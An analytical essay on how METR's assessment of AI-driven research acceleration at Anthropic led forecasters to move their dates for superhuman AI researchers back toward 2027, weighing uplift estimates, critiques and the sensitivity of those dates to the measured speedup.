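Anthropic's models seem to have kept improving faster in 2026. If AI companies had merely postponed their large training runs in 2025, the models of 2026 should have jumped ahead once and then improved at the old rate. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its earlier pace and that AI was causing most of the speedup. Within a week, the AI Futures Project had returned its forecasts to 2027.

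The forecasters returned to earlier dates because AI appeared to be speeding up AI research sooner than it does in the scenario, not because reality had caught up with the scenario on benchmarks and valuations. Those measures were part of the 75% pace they had calculated in August. The new dates therefore depend heavily on whether their estimate of this speedup is right.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

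The main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

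METR had much more access than outsiders usually get. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a description of what METR saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each domain and forecasts of a future model's results. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI improves AI.) But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR could not freely use the unreleased models or Anthropic's internal systems.

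Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR state its broadest conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check only the weaker evidence. METR adds that much of what was removed has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations are quite unsure how to put it together.

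The estimate of the acceleration rests on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic thus made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR settled on "about twice" for well-specified tasks and would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

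When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its speedup. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, which would probably leave its speedup intact.

The shape of the curve matters as much as its average slope. Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could show a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and no other change in the rate. The unreleased models that METR added rule out a jump with no other change. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If dprkay is right, an extrapolation at 1.9 times the earlier rate is too steep, because it treats a one-time gain as continuing growth.

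METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability metrics and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were largely a human invention, so this finding fits METR's account of late 2025.

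METR's reasons for the 80% are redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some support for its timing. It calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Why doubling progress takes so much help

Making AI progress twice as fast requires speeding up researchers by much more than two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the reasons. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.)

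Capability depends on both training compute and software, so if compute grows at its usual rate, better software has to supply the whole speedup. If software normally provides half of all progress, it has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. If it normally provides two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's figure is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not be responsible for the whole doubling.

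Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally and multiply together, so software progress rises with the square root of labor. Making software improve two to three times as fast then requires a labor uplift of 4 to 9 times (2² to 3²).

Finally, ideas get harder to find. A company that has moved quickly for several months has used up the easier improvements sooner, and its human staff is not growing any faster to compensate. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing to maintain the new pace.

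Suppose, in round numbers, that software efficiency normally grows fivefold a year, that AI has made it grow 2.5 times as fast for four months, and that β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.3. Software is then about 2.2 times as efficient as it would have been without the AI speedup. Each further percentage gain takes 27% more research effort, which means 62% more labor under the square-root rule, so the uplift needed rises from about 6 to about 10.

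Cotra also estimates an uplift of roughly 10, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower. An uplift of 10 means that each researcher can do everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times as fast. This speeds up research more than a tenfold increase in staff would, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

Informal reports from Anthropic's staff in October give a similar uplift, about 12. The company's April survey had averaged 4, so taken at face value, the part of uplift above 1 rose from 3 to 11 in six months, doubling every 3.2 months. In August, Kokotajlo had used a doubling time of five months. But the October number comes from emoji polls on Slack, and the April number comes from a different survey. Tadepalli notes that METR treats the Slack polls as very loose evidence.

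A smaller speedup also removes the need for a tenfold uplift. If the speedup is 1.4, METR's figure for all developers, and AI accounts for 80% of it, then AI makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast. Software then has to improve about 1.6 times as fast, which by the same square-root rule requires a labor uplift of only 2.6 before the adjustment for harder ideas, not far from the coding uplift of 2 that Kokotajlo had assumed in August. Cotra's argument implies that a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds, but it isn't evidence that the doubling happened.

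### How the forecasters got back to 2027

Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven acceleration factor of 1.7 from METR's two numbers. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. Taking 80% of the 0.9 by which the measured rate exceeds the old one gives 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.72.

They put this five months ahead of *AI 2027*. A rougher conversion gives a smaller lead. In the story, AI makes algorithms improve twice as fast as they otherwise would toward the end of 2026, and three times as fast in January 2027. If algorithms supply half of all progress, overall progress reaches 1.7 times its normal speed around the turn of the year, two or three months after METR's October assessment. Reality is ahead under either conversion, but the size of the lead depends on how much a speedup in algorithms speeds up overall progress.

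Few people had expected this. Under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive in the group, an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November had less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz, who was not surprised himself, reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had suggested a speedup of at least 1.5.

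Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

| Method | What it extends | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Recent progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | Staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
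| Uplift per ECI point | The growing gain in uplift from each further point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop that runs on software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulated runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The straight-line projection of research taste is perhaps the most informative, because it assumes no further feedback. If AI keeps improving at its recent speed, it reaches the taste of a top researcher in July 2027, or in September once the calculation allows for uncertainty about its parameters. A forecaster who doubts that AI progress will keep accelerating could still accept either date, provided the recent speed lasts.

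Labor uplift gives the latest date. It extends an exponential curve, which Lifland and colleagues think may be too slow because it ignores how automation speeds up further automation. On the other hand, staff may be exaggerating how much AI helps them now. Uplift per ECI point also depends on the staff's estimates. It puts SAR in December 2027 if they are accurate, and in July if AI was automating almost nothing a year ago and the whole speedup has come since.

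Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only on the condition that better software alone can keep the loop going.

For the last method, the forecasters used the unmodified AI Futures Model and kept only the runs in which AI-driven acceleration is 1.7 in November 2026. The median SAR date in those runs is February 2027. These runs are faster than the straight line partly because AI typically has the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026 and partly because they include further automation. Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May makes the dates later, because it excludes runs that climb more steeply. Even then, the amount of acceleration above 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months.

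Most of these dates fall within a year of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence. Lifland and colleagues say METR's assessment influenced their forecasts most, and at least two of the other methods rely on data or estimates from Anthropic. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures and also got near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027. An error in Anthropic's figures would affect every forecast that uses them.

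All the forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. In August, the earliest forecast came from Kokotajlo's model, which gave SAR even odds of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for the Automated Coder (AC) was then January 2030. An SAR must first meet the AC standard, so his AC median must have moved at least two years earlier in under three months.

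The forecasters disagree more about top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI). Their estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some have a median in 2027 and others a later one. In AI 2027, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) arrives in August 2027 and something like TED-AI arrives in November.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027, even though small errors in estimating the rate of an accelerating process can shift the predicted dates a lot.

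### Why the August model missed it

Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error in its parameters and structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates for the error concerns coding when AI is close to the automated coder (AC) milestone.

The model's equations suggest why that stage matters. If algorithms provide half of all progress, they must improve about 2.4 times as fast to produce an overall acceleration of 1.7. Faster coding can speed up research only up to a limit set by the available chips, and the forecasters' 90% interval for that limit started at a factor of 2. If the limit were 2, faster coding could not explain METR's estimate, however many AI coders Anthropic ran. So either the limit is higher, or AI has also begun to improve the choice of experiments.

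Most of the filtered runs include the second change, since their AI already has the research taste of a median researcher. This greatly affects what comes next, because the ceiling doesn't limit research taste. Two explanations that fit October equally well could therefore imply quite different takeoffs.

A third possibility is that the model was roughly right and METR's estimate is too high. Filtering ignores this, because it treats 1.7 as a fact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a speedup like this half the time if the true acceleration were at least 1.7, and 15% of the time if it were lower. Someone who fully trusted Kokotajlo's August model would then raise the probability of a true 1.7 from 4% to only

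(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.15) ≈ 12%

The forecasters moved much further than that, so they must have trusted their own model a good deal less than METR. That seems reasonable, given how often they had corrected the model by a year or more. But it also makes the February 2027 date hard to rely on, because that date comes from the most extreme few percent of runs of a model they had just found to be wrong.

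### Behind on benchmarks, ahead on feedback

In August, progress was at roughly 75% of the scenario's pace. By November, AI-driven acceleration, the variable that drives the scenario's second half, was ahead of the scenario. Both can be true because the 75% figure averages many kinds of progress since April 2025, while AI-driven acceleration is how much AI is speeding up progress at one moment.

Capability C can be lower than in the story while f(C), the speed of progress at that level, is higher. This happens if AI with a given benchmark score is more useful to researchers than the forecasters assumed. Valuations barely affect the loop.

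The two figures also come from different months, since the grading used information up to about July and METR's assessment describes October. If the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.2 for May is right, feedback was also behind schedule then, because AI 2027 has AI already speeding up overall progress by about a quarter in early 2026. If both estimates are right, feedback went from several months late to several months early in half a year. Either AI's usefulness to researchers rose extraordinarily fast over the summer, or at least one estimate is off.

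METR's figure also includes models that Anthropic had not released, while most of the benchmark predictions in the grading are about released models. If a company's research is speeding up, its internal models will get further ahead of its released ones, and public scores will reflect those gains only later.

Real events have not caught up with the AI 2027 scenario, and this evidence suggests they would do so slowly. In the scenario, AI speeds up overall progress by a factor of at most about 1.5 in November 2026. At a real-world factor of 1.7, events cover 1.13 months of the scenario each month, gaining about four days. At that rate, recovering a four-month lag would take two and a half years.

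The forecast dates moved because of a change in the estimated strength of the feedback, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research. Such a change has most of its effect near the end of the forecast, so stronger feedback can outweigh the whole early lag even while the benchmarks are still behind. If AI helps less than METR thinks, the lag remains and nothing offsets it.

### Is AI really causing the speedup?

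Tadepalli disputes METR's 80%, arguing that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experiment compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. A twofold speedup would then leave a factor of about 1.6 for AI's labor and everything else, slightly below 1.7.

Tadepalli's objection to the size of the uplift is more damaging. In an earlier post, Tadepalli found that staff working seven times as fast would be enough to explain an acceleration of 1.6. Under the square-root rule, it takes 49 times as many people to match a group working seven times as fast. So if AI makes each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers rather than give up its best models. By similar reasoning, it should be willing to give up 91% of its experiment compute instead.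 Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount or 30% of its compute. Both answers imply that the newer models make researchers about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12%.

The comparison leaves out any help GPT-5.2 already gave. That probably explains only a small part of the gap, because GPT-5.2 dates from the end of 2025, when AI was contributing little, and METR is also measuring the change since about then. Tadepalli thinks the true uplift is somewhat higher than the survey implies. The question's wording may also matter, because people asked for a multiple may readily answer "12 times" when they would hesitate to call themselves 1,100% more productive.

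Neither method measures output. People weighing a trade have to imagine working without a tool, and may underrate one that others on their team depend on. In a Slack poll, respondents may be thinking of the one task that went unusually well. Tadepalli gives a personal example of this second error. A review took eight hours with AI and would have taken a full working week without it, but that fivefold speedup doesn't apply to the rest of the job.

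Google DeepMind's recovery is further evidence against strong feedback. Tadepalli had expected better internal models to keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, but Google's new Gemini models closed much of the public gap within about six months. DeepMind's figures on research automation look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic. A company that gets little help from AI shouldn't be able to catch up with one that AI has made twice as fast, unless its internal models are still well behind or it had other advantages. Tadepalli accepts that some internal gap probably remains.

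### Tasks that are short, messy or hard to check

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam challenges the forecasts by comparing projected time horizons with what OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. At 80% success, METR time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The original AI 2027 curve gives a horizon more than 110 times as long as either company's.

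For the most capable AI of September 2026, the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than either projection implies, so the gap was widening.

Naam blames the benchmarks, because tests that a computer can score as pass or fail favor clear-cut tasks, while real work is messier. METR acknowledges part of the difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported two weeks after the Anthropic assessment that the abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

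Naam's critics have raised three main points: ECI may be the wrong measure for this purpose, Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks could drastically shorten a measured horizon. If 15% of tasks at every length are impossible, because of a missing file or a wrong instruction for example, the AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. But impossible tasks could explain the horizon's slow growth only if their share was rising.

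AI with a short time horizon can still provide a large uplift as long as people divide the work into pieces and check the results. But a short horizon is much harder to reconcile with an SAR in 2027, because an SAR has to run whole projects without that help. Naam's comparison therefore most weakens forecasts that extrapolate time horizons directly. The AI Futures Project had already stopped relying on such extrapolation alone in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the method's weaknesses huge. The November forecasts depend mostly on how fast Anthropic is moving, and data from OpenAI and Google provide little evidence about that.

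Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that AI models had failed a more direct test of research ability, which was to devise a training method as good as one people had recently invented. The result bears on research taste, the skill that matters most after coding. If AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September, as in most of the filtered runs, it might still fail such a test, since a median researcher would probably not have invented the method either. But the result is hard to reconcile with AI matching the very best researchers within a few months. It is also consistent with AI making human researchers much faster without being able to replace them.

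METR's measurement covers well-specified tasks, which limits what it can show about the later milestones. In ronbodkin's variant of the AI Futures Model, slower gains in hard-to-check judgment delay TED-AI from June 2027 to February 2029. A benchmark index would look much the same with or without that slowdown for some time, because benchmarks test what is easy to check. The acceleration at Anthropic is therefore almost no help in choosing between the two versions.

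Tadepalli makes a similar point about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People who expect that step to be slow can accept all of METR's findings and still expect it to be slow. The November forecast for TED-AI is therefore less well supported than the other November forecast.

### How much rests on one company

Studying a single company is less of a flaw here than in most surveys, because the scenario follows one leading developer, and AC and SAR are defined by what such a company could do without its staff. If Anthropic is the first to get a strong feedback loop, an industry-wide average would be misleading.

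The problem is that the size of the speedup matters so much, and METR's own estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The simple feedback equation shows how sensitive the dates are. With f(C) = e^(kC), the inverse of research speed falls by the same amount each month, and the runaway comes when it reaches zero. Two observations six months apart are then enough to date it. If AI-driven acceleration was f₁ in May 2026 and f₂ in November, the remaining wait in months is

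6 × f₁ / (f₂ − f₁)

Every row of the table uses the forecasters' figure of 1.2 for May, while the November figure varies. AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, on a logarithmic scale, in every row except the one for experiment compute.

| Estimate of the overall speedup | AI-driven acceleration | Wait in months | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 2.3 | 7 | June 2027 |
| 1.9 to 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.7 | 14 | January 2028 |
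| 2, less a factor of 1.24 for experiment compute | 1.6 | 18 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.63 (dprkay's slope after the jump) | 1.5 | 26 | January 2029 |
| 1.5 (bottom of METR's interval) | 1.4 | 39 | Early 2030 |
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.3 | 66 | Spring 2032 |

The central estimate is within weeks of the scenario's date for superintelligence, partly by luck. The example leaves out training runs, any ceiling on coding and any slowdown in compute. A compute slowdown would delay the later dates further. The May figure is also uncertain. If it were 1.1 and November's were still 1.7, the runaway would come in October 2027.

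The table omits the uplift implied by OpenAI's survey. That uplift gives an acceleration of about 1.1, which is lower than the figure for May, so there would be no growth to extrapolate.

Replacing METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic with its estimate for all developers shifts the date of the runaway by more than four years. The measured lag at the end of 2025 was about three months, so a modest error in the speedup now affects the later dates far more than any uncertainty the gradings of 2025 could resolve.
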